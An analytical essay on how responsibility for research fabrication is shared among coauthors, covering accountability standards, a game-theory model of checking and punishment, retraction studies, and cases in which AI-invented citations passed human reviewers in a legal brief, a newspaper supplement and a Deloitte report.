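Suppose four people publish a paper on a membrane that removes lead from drinking water. A chemist makes 30 membranes, each usable only once, and sends them to another laboratory. There, a measurer runs contaminated water through each one and records how much lead is left. The results are disappointing, so the measurer adds ten invented results that look better and sends a spreadsheet with 40 rows to a statistician. The senior author, who heads the measurer's laboratory, writes the paper. Only the measurer and the senior author can open the instrument's output files.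 All four approve a manuscript that reports tests of 40 membranes.

The chemist and the statistician might not qualify as authors. The Council of Science Editors describes a consensus that supplying materials or doing an isolated analysis does not on its own justify authorship. So suppose both also helped design the study.

The table shows what each of the three honest authors would answer for.

| Standard | Chemist | Statistician | Senior author |
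|---|---|---|---|
| Joint responsibility | The whole paper, unless it limits the chemist's share | The whole paper, unless it limits the statistician's share | The whole paper, unless it limits the senior author's share |
| Divided responsibility | The membranes, and help with later questions | The analysis, and help with later questions | The text and the running of the study, and help with later questions |
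| Guarantor | The membranes | The analysis | The whole paper, as guarantor |
| Role-based duties | Checks the group assigned to the supplier | Checks the group assigned to the analyst | Overview of the project, supervision of the measurer and any assigned checks |

Under all four standards, the measurer is to blame for the fabrication. The choice of standard also matters little if the chemist notices the number 40 and keeps quiet. ALLEA counts ignoring other people's possible violations as an unacceptable practice in its own right, and Helgesson and Eriksson would blame a coauthor who suspected misconduct and did nothing. Even if the chemist is responsible only for the membranes, that includes their number. Under the codes, once somebody questions the paper, the honest authors should help settle the matter. The chemist has a shipping record, the statistician has the spreadsheet, and the senior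 author can open the instrument files.

The standards lead to different conclusions if the chemist reads the manuscript quickly and misses the number. Under joint responsibility, if no statement limits anyone's share, the chemist is as responsible for the ten invented rows as the senior author, which seems too harsh. Under divided responsibility, the chemist has still fallen slightly short, because ICMJE expects an author to help draft the manuscript or critically review it. Under a role-based standard, the chemist's responsibility depends on whether anyone asked them to confirm the membrane details, which would be a sensible request to make of every supplier.

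How much the statistician had to check depends on what the group asked for. If the job was only to analyze the 40 rows, a statistician who described them correctly has done everything that divided responsibility clearly requires. If the group also asked the statistician to check whether the rows looked like real measurements, running only the planned test would be a failure, although the ten invented rows might have passed that check too.

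Divided responsibility is least plausible when applied to the senior author, who never opened the instrument files. The senior author could have discovered the fabrication by counting the files, yet can claim that the measurements were someone else's part. A guarantor has no such excuse, particularly under the American Psychological Association's wording. But the guarantor standard works well here only because the senior author has access to the files. If the measurer worked at another university, the guarantor might have to answer for records they weren't allowed to see. The standard also wouldn't protect anyone if the guarantor were the fabricator.

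Role-based duties give the most reasonable answer for all three honest authors if the group assigned them before the work began. Many groups don't, so an investigator has to decide afterwards what each role should have included.

Distinguishing accountability from blame resolves part of the disagreement. All four authors can be accountable for the paper, but only the measurer is to blame for the fabrication, although the senior author may deserve some blame for poor supervision. ALLEA's code doesn't specify whether "responsible" means accountable or blameworthy, so it may be less harsh than it sounds.

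### What raises the duty

The Beasley committee thought responsibility should depend on expertise, seniority and level of participation, and most of the other views can accept at least the first two. Carlos Moraes, a neuroscientist at the University of Miami who lost several papers to a colleague's misconduct, told The Scientist that trust is unavoidable when a technique is beyond one's expertise. Where he can judge the work, he now advises getting all the data, including the "so-called 'unimportant controls'", not just the final bar graph. But some checks take very little expertise. Anyone who knew the chemist had sent 30 membranes could have seen that 40 was wrong.

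People cannot check records that they cannot open, but authors can usually ask for access before they put their names on a paper, and a refusal is a reason for concern. Senior authors have a greater duty to check, partly because they can ask for the original files without risking their careers and partly because they often supervise the people who take the measurements. Asking is riskier for junior researchers, and Broockman's friends and advisers told him to keep quiet about LaCour's data. If junior researchers see evidence of misconduct, they still have a duty to act, but they can fulfil it by telling someone with more power to investigate.

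An important and surprising result also calls for more checking, and even Hardwig, who argues for relying on others, makes an exception for it. But excitement about such a result can lead people to check less, as it did with the senior scientist in Machery's example.

The duty to check is probably strongest for the last person in the chain who can see the originals. After the membrane results leave the laboratory, the statistician, the reviewers and the readers can examine only the spreadsheet or what the authors have made from it, so none of them, however many there are, can do the senior author's check. Sometimes only the person who supplied the result can see the originals, as with Desai at Surgisphere. The other authors then cannot check them, but they can insist on an independent audit before they sign. Mehra and two of his coauthors asked for one only after *The Lancet* had published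 their paper.

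## Would punishing deceived coauthors reduce fabrication?

A senior author who expects no penalty for a colleague's fraud has little to gain from checking the instrument files. One response is to penalise deceived coauthors even if they are blameless, so that others in their position will check more carefully. Dömötör, Maniadis and Tsakas (2024), in *Optimal Culpability in Research Teams*, used game theory to examine this idea and concluded that holding the whole team accountable works better than punishing only the guilty when no available punishment is severe enough to deter the guilty.

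### Two scientists, one possible cheat

In the model, a junior scientist does the experiments and can cheat to improve the paper's chances. A senior scientist cannot cheat and cannot see whether the junior has done so, but has three options:

- Walk away from the project, which leaves both scientists with nothing.
- Proceed without checking.
- Check the junior's work, then proceed if it looks honest and walk away if it looks fraudulent.

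A check with precision z, where z is at most ½, gives the right answer with probability ½ + z. At z = 0.2, for example, it is right 70% of the time. The check costs the senior z²/2, so doubling its precision quadruples its cost.

After publication, an outside authority detects some frauds and never accuses an honest team. If it misses a fraud, both scientists gain more than they would have from an honest paper. Another assumption is that cheating benefits the junior on average, despite the risk of punishment.

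Suppose the authority punishes only the cheat. When it detects a fraud, the senior loses the value of the paper but nothing more. Because the authority might miss the fraud, a fraudulent paper is still worth more to the senior, on average, than abandoning the project. Checking takes effort and can only lead the senior to abandon a project that would have been worth something. So the senior never checks, and the junior, who can foresee this, always cheats.

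Punishing seniors who knew about the fraud, along with the fabricator, doesn't reduce fabrication. In the model, a senior can find out only by checking, so one who doesn't check avoids the punishment. This rule resembles Helgesson and Eriksson's view of when coauthors deserve blame. It may be fair, but on its own it gives seniors no reason to check.

### Making the senior scientist pay

Under group accountability, the authority punishes both scientists for any fraud it detects, whether or not the senior checked. The penalty has to be large enough to make a fraudulent paper worse for the senior, on average, than no paper. Let a be this average loss, b the senior's gain from an honest paper, and p the chance that the junior cheats. A senior who proceeds without checking can expect to gain

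(1 − p)b − pa

A senior who checks will complete an honest project with probability ½ + z and a fraudulent one with probability ½ − z, and can expect to gain

(1 − p)(½ + z)b − p(½ − z)a − z²/2

A little more precision adds to the senior's gains at the rate pa + (1 − p)b and to the costs at the rate z. The best precision is the one at which these are equal:

z = pa + (1 − p)b

With this precision, the expected gain from checking is ½[(1 − p)b − pa] + z²/2. Checking and not checking are therefore equally good when

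z² = (1 − p)b − pa

The senior does better not to check if p is below this threshold, to check if p is somewhat above it, and to walk away if p is very high.

Neither scientist can stick to one strategy. If the senior never checked, the junior would always cheat, and the senior would then do better to walk away. If the senior checked every project precisely enough, the junior would stop cheating and the checks would be wasted. Dömötör and colleagues focus on the outcome in which the junior cheats with the probability p that makes the senior indifferent, and the senior checks only some projects.

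How often the senior checks the junior's work depends on the junior's temptation to cheat, k. This is the difference between what a completed fraudulent project and a completed honest one are worth to the junior, divided by twice their sum. If fraud is worth one and a half times as much as honest work, k is 0.1. The senior skips the check with probability (z − k)/(z + k), which leaves the junior equally well off whether they cheat or not.

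### A worked example

Let b = 0.2 and k = 0.1, and start with a = 0.2. Because a and b are equal, the best precision is 0.2 whatever p is. The condition for indifference becomes 0.04 = 0.2 − 0.4p, so the junior cheats with probability 0.40. The senior skips the check with probability 0.1/0.3, or one third.

A fraudulent project gets through if the senior skips the check (probability 1/3) or runs it and gets the wrong answer (2/3 × 0.3), so the total probability is 0.533. Since 40% of projects are fraudulent, completed frauds are 0.4 × 0.533 = 0.213 of all projects started. An honest project gets through with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.8, so completed honest projects are 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of all projects started. The fraudulent share of completed projects is 0.213/0.693, or about 31%.

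If a rises to 0.4, the best precision is 0.2 + 0.2p and the condition becomes (0.2 + 0.2p)² = 0.2 − 0.6p, which gives p ≈ 0.232. The other figures follow as before.

| | a = 0.2 | a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the junior cheats | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Precision of a check | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Chance that the senior skips the check | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Completed frauds, per project started | 0.21 | 0.13 |
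| Completed honest projects, per project started | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Fraudulent share of completed projects | 31% | 17% |

The senior checks more carefully but less often, so any given fraud is slightly more likely to get through (57% instead of 53%). The improvement comes entirely from the junior cheating less. If the penalty rose while the junior still cheated 40% of the time, the senior would check every project, and cheating would no longer be worthwhile. As the junior cheated less, the senior could check less often, until the junior's cheating rate settled at 23%.

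Under guarantor accountability, the authority punishes only the senior, and the junior only loses the paper. This raises k to its maximum, which makes the senior check more. The junior cheats no more often than before, because k does not appear in the equation for p. With a = b = 0.2, raising k from 0.1 to 0.2 would make the senior check every project. The fraudulent share of completed projects would fall from 31% to 22%, but the number of honest projects completed per project started would also fall, from 0.48 to 0.42. If the temptation grew much larger, checking could not offset it and the collaboration would break down.

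Dömötör and colleagues judge each policy by the amount of honest research minus the amount of fraudulent research. By this measure, the senior should always face the largest possible penalty. The junior should too if b is small, but if b is large, the junior's penalty should be as small as possible, which is the guarantor rule. They acknowledge that leaving the cheat unpunished raises ethical concerns.

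### How much depends on the assumptions?

The case for group accountability assumes that nobody can punish the junior enough to deter fraud. In the example, fraud is worth half an honest paper more to the junior than honest work. If the authority detects one fraud in ten, an extra penalty worth five honest papers to the junior would cancel this advantage and end all the cheating. At the same detection rate, raising *a* from 0.2 to 0.4 takes an extra penalty worth ten honest papers to the senior, and 17% of completed projects are still fraudulent.

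Punishing the junior more would plainly be better, if possible, but Dömötör and colleagues reply that junior scientists have little reputation to lose and normally face no penalty worse than the end of a career. They leave open whether to use criminal law more often. Better detection would also help, because it lowers the penalty needed to deter the junior. That penalty is nine times the extra gain from an undetected fraud if the authority detects one fraud in ten, but only equal to that gain if it detects half.

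The example also has far more cheating than most scientists would expect from their colleagues. With a = 0.4, a senior who thinks the chance of cheating is below 23% does best not to check. For a senior who puts it at 2%, checking would become worthwhile only if a were about 5.3, more than ten times the model's maximum. Cheating is so common in the model because every junior will cheat if they would benefit. If most real juniors never would, a penalty could hurt deceived seniors without changing what they do.

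On the other hand, checks in the model take a lot of effort and are unreliable. At z = 0.2, a check takes effort worth a tenth of the value of an honest paper and is wrong 30% of the time. Green could have learned much more with much less effort by calling LaCour's supposed survey firm. Where such checks exist, a mild penalty or just a clear instruction to make the call might be enough. Dömötör and colleagues cite an earlier model by Marx and Squintani in which monitoring can improve a team's results without any group penalty, as long as it is part of someone's assigned job.

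False accusations would matter because the penalties have to be large. If the authority detects one fraud in ten, a = 0.4 requires a penalty at least as large as the senior's gain from 30 honest papers. If the authority also wrongly accused one honest team in a hundred, the senior's average gain from an honest project would fall by at least 30%.

Many real teams have several people who could check, and each may leave it to the others. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) models such teams, though it studies effort in general, not fraud. In the model, the manager sees only whether a project succeeded, and does not want to blame anyone who wasn't really responsible for a failure. If the whole team is formally responsible, the manager can't tell who should have taken the lead, so blames nobody. The members foresee this and do nothing. Naming one responsible person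 solves the problem, but only if the manager cannot blame the others.

Dömötör and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the authority will carry out the punishment it announced, even if it looks unfair afterwards. Misconduct inquiries have often been more like Li and Schnedler's manager. The Beasley committee, for example, cleared all of Schön's coauthors. A written rule will not deter scientists who expect similar leniency.

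Finally, the model always allows another outcome, in which the senior expects so much cheating that they walk away from every project. The junior then gains nothing by being honest, so the mistrust persists. Dömötör and colleagues set this outcome aside because both scientists would prefer the outcome in the example, but nothing in the model guarantees that they will reach it. Harsher punishment also makes walking away more tempting. Raising a from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the chance of cheating above which the senior walks away from 60% to 48%.

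### Is it fair to punish someone who checked?

Group accountability punishes the senior even for frauds they checked for and missed. In the example with a = 0.4, about a quarter of completed frauds have passed a check. Hussinger and Pellens (2019), in *Scientific misconduct and accountability in teams*, agree with Helgesson and Eriksson that it is unjust to punish innocent coauthors. They make an exception for coauthors who implicated themselves by failing to act, but think this needs proof.

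A defender of group accountability could point out that seniors as a whole benefit. In the example, doubling a makes the junior cheat less, which raises the senior's average gain per project from 0.04 to about 0.06. But the punishment falls on the few seniors whose colleagues' frauds are discovered, and some of them will have checked as carefully as anyone.

Excusing every senior who checked, which might seem fairer, would lead seniors to prefer a careless check, because they would benefit from any fraud that both the check and the authority missed. The excuse would have to depend on doing a specified check properly, such as comparing the spreadsheet with the instrument files. This is close to the role-based duties that Helgesson and Eriksson propose, and it would punish people only for something they had failed to do.

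### Should the first author answer for the paper?

Hussinger and Pellens also propose a guarantor, but for a different reason. To learn which authors commit misconduct, they examined 80 cases in which the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) had found someone guilty. The cases involved 184 retracted or corrected papers, each with one guilty author. Biomedical papers usually list the main experimenter first, the senior scientist last, and those who contributed less in between.

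The guilty author was listed first on 65% of the papers and last on 18%. After adjusting for the number of authors, the year and who was the corresponding author, Hussinger and Pellens estimated that first authors were 37.8 percentage points more likely to be guilty than middle authors. Corresponding authors were 13.7 points more likely than others. The 8-point difference between last and middle authors could have been due to chance.

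They concluded that holding principal authors accountable, especially first authors, would usually reach the guilty person and spare most bystanders. But by their figures, holding only the first author accountable would have meant blaming the wrong person for about 35% of the papers. The sample also includes only people whom ORI found guilty, and investigators may find it easier to build a case against a first author. The judge in Kreipke's case, for instance, treated that position as evidence of responsibility. In about a quarter of the cases, the scientist denied the finding or appealed, although excluding these cases made little difference.

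Daniele Fanelli called the proposal illogical. "Only whoever has knowingly lied, cheated or stolen should be punished," he said in *First Author Should Be Responsible for Paper Accuracy* (Yeager, 2019). He added that a dishonest collaborator can easily fool even a vigilant coauthor. His criticism is strongest against a rule that punishes first authors because of what other first authors have done. Hussinger and Pellens do not go that far, since they would hold the guilty person accountable once an investigation had identified who it was.

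Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist and research ethicist at the University of Tennessee, thought the proposal might be the best option available. But he worried that the guarantor could take the blame for misconduct that is hard to detect, and he wanted investigators to look at the whole team. This is a good reason not to let the rule replace an investigation, because an institution that already had someone to hold accountable might not look hard for anyone else.

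The two proposals for a guarantor also conflict. In the model by Dömötör and colleagues, the guarantor is the senior scientist, who cannot cheat and has a reason to check because of the penalty. Hussinger and Pellens favour the first author, largely because that person is the most likely to have cheated. But if the first author did cheat, making that person the guarantor gives nobody else a reason to check. Hussinger and Pellens's data broadly support the model's assumption that the person doing the experiments is the most likely to cheat. The 18% of papers with a guilty last author are exceptions, and in those the people in a position to notice may have been juniors with little power to demand records.

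### What innocent collaborators already lose

Even without a formal penalty, scientists can suffer for a colleague's misconduct. *The career effects of scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) compared faculty members who had a paper retracted with similar scientists who had not. Citations to the first group's earlier, unretracted papers fell by 10% on average. This figure covers retractions for honest mistakes as well as fraud, so it doesn't measure what a fabricator's innocent coauthors lose.

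*The reverse Matthew effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examined how the loss is shared within a team by comparing the authors' other papers with papers that had been gathering citations at a similar rate before the retraction. The most eminent authors largely escaped the loss, while their less eminent coauthors lost disproportionately. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) found that researchers often stop publishing after a retraction, particularly if they have little experience.

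The clearest evidence about innocent people concerns scientists who had no part in the fraudulent work. In *Guilt by association*, Hussinger and Pellens studied 36 ORI cases announced between 1993 and 2008. They identified 856 people who had published with the guilty scientist in the previous five years, but not on the work named in ORI's finding. They compared these people with 1,149 collaborators of scientists with similar grants, and considered only papers written without the guilty scientist.

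After ORI announced its finding, the collaborators' papers received 8 to 9% fewer citations than expected based on the comparison group. The collaborators published about as many papers as before, which suggests that other scientists trusted them less, not that they were working less. Some of the drop might also have come from scientists leaving a topic that the fraud had discredited. The quarter of collaborators with the fewest previous citations lost 34% and the next quarter lost 20%, while the most cited quarter had no clear loss.

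These losses are poorly suited to deterring fraud because they fall on people who never worked on the fraudulent project and could not have checked it, whereas the penalty in the model works because it falls on the person who can check the project. The losses are also heaviest for those with the least standing. None of these studies measured whether scientists check their colleagues' work more carefully when they have more to lose, so the main prediction of the deterrence argument remains untested.

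Hussinger and Pellens argue that such losses also discourage scientists from reporting a collaborator. The model omits this problem because the senior makes decisions only before publication. Seniors who discover the fraud afterwards, and know that the authority detects one fraud in ten, face a 10% chance of punishment if they keep quiet and certain punishment if they report it. A penalty meant to encourage checking before publication would therefore give seniors a reason not to report fraud they discover later.

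An institution could reduce this problem by exempting coauthors who come forward from punishment, and scientists already seem to make a similar exception informally. *Does Science Self-Correct?* describes an earlier study by Jin and colleagues, which found that citations to authors' other work fell by about 10% when someone else had reported the problem. There was no detectable loss when authors had reported it themselves, as happened in about 22% of retractions. However, people may be more willing to report their own honest mistakes than a colleague's fraud, so a coauthor who exposes a fabricator cannot count on the same treatment.

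## How does content invented by AI get past several human reviewers?

In April 2025 four lawyers from two American firms worked on a ten-page brief that cited court decisions an AI system had made up, and none of them noticed before one of the firms filed it. Nobody had lied to them. In most of the human cases, someone in the chain knew the data were false, as the technician did with the eight mouse samples. When the false content comes from an AI system, perhaps nobody knows it is false, including the person who used the system.

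### An outline passed between two law firms

The client, Jackie Lacey, had sued her insurer, State Farm, over its handling of a claim, and wanted to see internal documents that the company was withholding as legally privileged. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, an outsider who handles part of a case for the court. On 7 April he asked both sides for further briefs on the privilege dispute. The federal court for the Central District of California later published his ruling in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal., 2025), along with sworn declarations from three of Lacey's lawyers that trace how the citations passed from person to person.

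Trent Copeland, a partner at the firm Ellis George and the most senior lawyer on the team, was preparing for a trial. He researched the issue with Google's Gemini and two legal AI tools, and on 9 April he emailed an outline to a partner and an associate at a second firm, K&L Gates. He didn't mention the AI tools. The associate turned the outline into a brief, both partners commented on the draft, and another Ellis George lawyer helped revise it. Copeland's firm filed it around noon on 14 April.

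Each of the three lawyers who gave declarations had assumed that the checking happened at a different stage:

- The associate assumed that Copeland had checked the outline's citations before sending it. He verified every case he had found himself, but not Copeland's. He had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards.
- Copeland believed his notes were accurate, and assumed that the people drafting the brief would check the citations.
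- The K&L Gates partner presumed that Copeland's firm would check them before filing. He had worked with Copeland for years and "did not doubt the accuracy of any of those citations".

Neither K&L Gates lawyer asked Copeland where the citations came from. That question might well have worked better than Batlogg's questions to Schön, who was hiding a fraud. Copeland had no obvious reason to conceal his use of AI, since his own firm had recently introduced him to one of the tools in a training session. Asking him whether the citations were correct would have been less useful, because he thought they were.

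Wilner caught the problem because he found the brief persuasive and wanted to read the decisions it cited. One of them, *Booth v. Allstate*, did not seem to exist. A long quotation from another, *National Steel Products*, did not appear in the real decision. At about four that afternoon he emailed the lawyers about both, and by about six they had filed a new version without the false material he had identified. The associate wrote to him that the two references had been "inadvertently included". The new version still contained about half a dozen other AI errors.

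The associate had checked the replacements but not the rest of the brief. The K&L Gates partner thought the errors were most likely limited to the two citations Wilner had named, and that problems uploading the document had probably caused them. But a citation to a decision that doesn't exist is a reason to doubt everything else from the same source. A bad upload might produce stray text or a wrong page number, but it could hardly produce a complete case name, volume, page and quotation.

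The next day Wilner ordered Copeland or the K&L Gates partner to check every citation personally. Within three days both partners and the associate had each done so, and their lists of errors were almost identical. Any one of these checks, done before filing, would have caught the errors.

By Wilner's count, about nine of the 27 citations were wrong. At least two of the decisions did not exist. Several others were real decisions with invented quotations, which are harder to catch because someone who looks up the case will find it and may not check the quotation. The mildest errors were wrong page numbers.

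### Why the special master punished both firms

Wilner could impose sanctions under the court's inherent powers only if he found bad faith or something "tantamount to bad faith". Recklessness is enough only when combined with another factor, such as an improper purpose. The two firms argued that nobody had meant to deceive Wilner, that the brief had described the law correctly, and that State Farm had lost nothing because both sides had filed at the same time. K&L Gates also argued that it had no reason to doubt its "trusted co-counsel" and had neither signed nor filed the brief.

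Wilner found three failures: using AI without disclosing it, not checking the first brief, and filing a second defective brief, again without disclosing the AI use. He thought the third was perhaps the worst. He concluded that together they amounted to reckless conduct with the improper purpose of trying to influence his analysis. He called the argument that the law was right anyway "a pretty weak no-harm, no-foul defense".

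The finding of improper purpose is the least convincing part of this reasoning. Lawyers write every brief to influence a judge, and doing so is not improper when they believe their citations are real. The finding makes more sense for the second brief, because by then the lawyers knew that two citations were false and Copeland knew he had used AI, yet their explanation to Wilner suggested a clerical error.

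Wilner struck out the briefs and refused to order any of the disclosure Lacey had asked for. He also ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them, $26,100 for his own work on the matter and $5,000 towards State Farm's legal fees. He called the affair a "collective debacle" but did not penalise any individual lawyer, because he found their admissions and apologies sincere.

This is close to the group accountability that Dömötör and colleagues modelled, since both firms had to pay and Wilner did not need to decide which lawyer should have done the check. Wilner acknowledged that the client, Lacey, was not at fault and protected her from the bill, but she still lost her chance of getting the documents through that motion.

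He also admitted that he had almost included the invented decisions in an order of his own. Lawyers could then have cited that order as support for them, and anyone who checked the citation would have found a genuine ruling.

### Ten books that nobody wrote

On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* included a summer guide called "Heat Index", with a list of 15 recommended books. Belshaw reports in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in* that ten of the titles and their descriptions were false, though the authors were real. For example, the list credited Isabel Allende with a climate novel called *Tidewater*, which she never wrote. The Philadelphia Inquirer had published the same guide three days earlier, according to its article *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). An article in the guide about hammocks cited journal articles that were either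 invented or impossible to verify. The guide also contained phony experts and quotations, Telander writes in *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism*.

Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, put the guide together in February with the help of AI and did not check the results. He then sold it to King Features, which supplies comics, columns and supplements to newspapers. King Features prohibits its writers from using AI to create content, and Buscaglia did not disclose that he had used it. Bauder (2025) reports in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* that it was unclear who at the company was responsible for editing his work.

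The *Sun-Times*'s circulation department, not its newsroom, had bought the guide. Nobody at Chicago Public Media, the paper's parent organisation, reviewed it. Victor Lim, a vice president there, said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that because the guide came from a newspaper publisher, "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process for this". The *Inquirer*'s newsroom was not involved either, although the paper's name was on the cover.

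A reader would have seen a newspaper's name on the guide and reasonably supposed that an editor had read it. The Lacey brief had several human reviewers who did not check the citations. "Heat Index" passed through two companies but may have had no reviewer between Buscaglia and the public.

Misplaced trust in a supplier explains both the Sun-Times guide and the Lacey case. Belshaw quotes the writer Dan Sinker, who blamed the guide on indifference by its writer, its editors and the people who bought and sold it. That may be true of a throwaway supplement, but the associate in Lacey was careful with every case he had found himself. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* even defends the circulation department's trust as not unreasonable, given the size and reputation of King Features and its owner, the publisher Hearst. But as with Green's canvassing paper,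 a good reputation did not show that anyone had checked the work.

On the evening of 19 May, a book blogger known as Tina TBR posted a photograph of the list on Instagram and pointed out that many of the titles were fake. One of her followers reposted the photograph the next morning, and it spread quickly. When a colleague alerted Melissa Bell, the chief executive of Chicago Public Media, she at first thought the photograph was an AI-generated joke.

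The blogger needed only some knowledge of what well-known novelists had written. An editor could have made the same check on a bookseller's website in a few minutes. Bell later wrote that AI had not put the stories into print and that "people made choices to allow this to happen". A standards team and newsroom editors now review material that Chicago Public Media buys from outside, and the organization labels it so readers can see where it came from.

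### A client that did check the footnotes

In a third case, the recipient looked at the references before publication and still missed the invented ones. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the department's system for penalising jobseekers who do not meet the conditions of their benefits. Newsday reported that the contract was worth A$440,000.

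The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had agreed that Deloitte could use certain AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations. In a letter released by the department, deputy secretary Tania Rishniw noted that Deloitte had confirmed these tools had probably contributed to the errors. She complained that when the firm apologised, it had not told the department that AI was the cause.

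On 1 July 2025, three days before the date of the final report, an official at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sent Deloitte a list of twelve "formatting issues" in the draft. Nine were broken links in footnotes, so somebody had evidently clicked through the references. But other department correspondence shows that officials later checked the footnotes line by line and marked every source behind those broken links as accurate. Six of the nine links had failed only because of a stray space in the address. The invented books and articles that critics later identified had no links, so clicking through the references could not have exposed them.

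Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, alerted the media that the published report was "full of fabricated references" (Fortune, 2025). On 22 August a journalist asked the department about two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed. A few days later the journalist asked about a quotation attributed to a federal judge and cited to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs.

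Like the blogger, Rudge was an outsider who knew the subject. Specialists are better placed to spot invented references because these usually name real authors. A book by Crawford on welfare law looks credible to an official, but someone who follows her work may wonder why they have never heard of it. Crawford herself could have settled the matter, but nobody asked her before publication.

In its first proposed statement to the press, Deloitte said that "the content of each article referenced is accurate" and that a few titles did not fully match their sources. But at least one of the cited articles, attributed to Carolyn Adams, did not exist. Deloitte suggested replacing it with a real article by Adams about the structure of the Australian information commissioner's office, although the invented one was supposedly about social security.

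Lacey's lawyers had done something similar when they offered real decisions from other courts to support the sentence for which they had cited *Booth*. In both cases the authors kept the claim and looked for a new source. The new source may support the claim, but it cannot be the evidence the author originally relied on. It also removes the clearest sign that the author may have had no evidence.

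The department's own check was imperfect too. Deloitte had repeatedly cited a Commonwealth Ombudsman report under the wrong number, and officials flagged the mistake in some footnotes but marked the citation as accurate in others. They were better at catching the invented works, which they repeatedly recorded as nonexistent or impossible to find.

Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587, just over a fifth of the price, and the firm agreed to a partial refund. Deloitte issued a corrected version and insisted that the changes did not affect its findings. That is plausible for the findings that came from the computer code, but harder to accept for the legal discussion, where the footnotes were supposed to show what the argument was based on.

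Other consultants' reports have had similar problems. In November 2025, Fortune covered a million-dollar Deloitte report for a government in Canada that also contained apparently AI-generated research. In June 2026, Hale reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that a publication about AI by the consulting firm KPMG was full of AI hallucinations.

Most of the organisations in these chains already had rules about AI. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI tools without special training, King Features prohibited AI-generated content, and Deloitte required staff to tell clients when they used AI. But K&L Gates's rule applied only to its own lawyers, and the other two depended on the user to comply or admit using AI. None of these rules led the next person in the chain to check material that arrived without a warning, and someone who knows that a supplier prohibits AI may even check less.

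### How common are invented references in science?

The largest audit of biomedical papers so far appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues examined about 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers that cited at least one nonexistent work:

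| Period | Papers affected | Per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 22 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36 |

The researchers took their papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free online archive. According to the text of their letter in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, their software extracted 125.6 million references and kept those with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each article it lists. HealthDay (2026) reported that this left 97.1 million references and excluded 23%. The team used AI to separate fabrications from harmless discrepancies, such as an informally shortened title. It classified 4,046 references as likely fakes, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

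The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* reports detected fakes in nearly 3,000 papers, with an average of about 1.4 in each. Papers in the audit had about 51 references each, so a peer reviewer who looked up five at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding the fake in a paper that had only one. The reviewer would also have trouble knowing which five to check because, as Topaz and colleagues point out, the fabricated references are often correctly formatted, with real researchers' names and plausible dates.

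The audit probably missed many fabrications. An invented article has no PubMed identifier, so a fake reference could enter the sample only if it carried another article's identifier. Many fakes are therefore likely to be among the 23% of references that the team excluded. Practical Neurology notes that the researchers estimated how many of the references they flagged were really fabricated, but not how many fabrications they missed.

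They also could not determine what caused the fabrications. They mention careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research papers, as possible causes. The sharp rise after 2023 makes AI a likely cause of much of the increase, but paper mills could be using AI too. An honest author who trusted a chatbot would end up with the same kind of fabricated reference as a fraudster who didn't care whether it was real.

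*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates the rate of AI-invented citations without judging whether each suspicious reference is fake. In four large collections of papers, it tracks the share of citations that cannot be matched to any known work. Some citations were unmatched before language models existed, because authors misspell titles and databases have gaps, so the study uses the earlier rate as a baseline and attributes the increase above it to AI. For example, if the unmatched share rose from 2% to 3%, the study would estimate that AI had invented 1% of citations.

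This method can include works that have no PubMed identifier, and it removes ordinary errors without anyone inspecting them. However, it cannot identify which citations are fake. It also assumes that ordinary errors would have stayed at the old rate. If authors began to cite more web pages or works in languages that the databases cover poorly, the estimate would rise even if AI had invented nothing. The *Lancet* audit avoids this weakness because it identifies particular references that someone can look up. The two methods are therefore useful checks on each other.

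Both approaches detect only works that don't exist. They would miss an invented quotation attributed to a real source, as with *National Steel Products*, and they cannot detect an invented measurement, which nobody can look up in a catalogue. Citations to nonexistent works are the easiest AI inventions to check, yet they have already passed authors, reviewers and editors thousands of times. That is a reason to worry about invented results, which are much harder to check.

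### Are invented references becoming rarer?

Language models have improved. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier study by Walters and Wilder of two OpenAI models that are now old. GPT-3.5 entirely fabricated 55% of its citations, compared with 18% for its successor, GPT-4.

A larger and more recent test, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), compared ten commercial models and checked 69,557 citations against three sources. Improvement varied by provider, so users cannot assume that a newer model will invent fewer references. The models produced no formal citations in 3,030 responses where nobody had asked for one, so all the fabricated citations followed a request to cite.

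Deloitte made a request of this kind when it used AI to complete citations. Someone who gives a model a claim and asks for a supporting reference risks getting an invented one if the model has no suitable source to draw on. Asking a model to format a reference the author has already found should be safer, though the author would still need to compare the result with the original.

The study also found that when at least three models gave the same citation, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6%, presumably because different models seldom invent the same details. Checking whether models agree is more informative than asking one model to confirm its own answer, but it would also discard real works that only one model knows.

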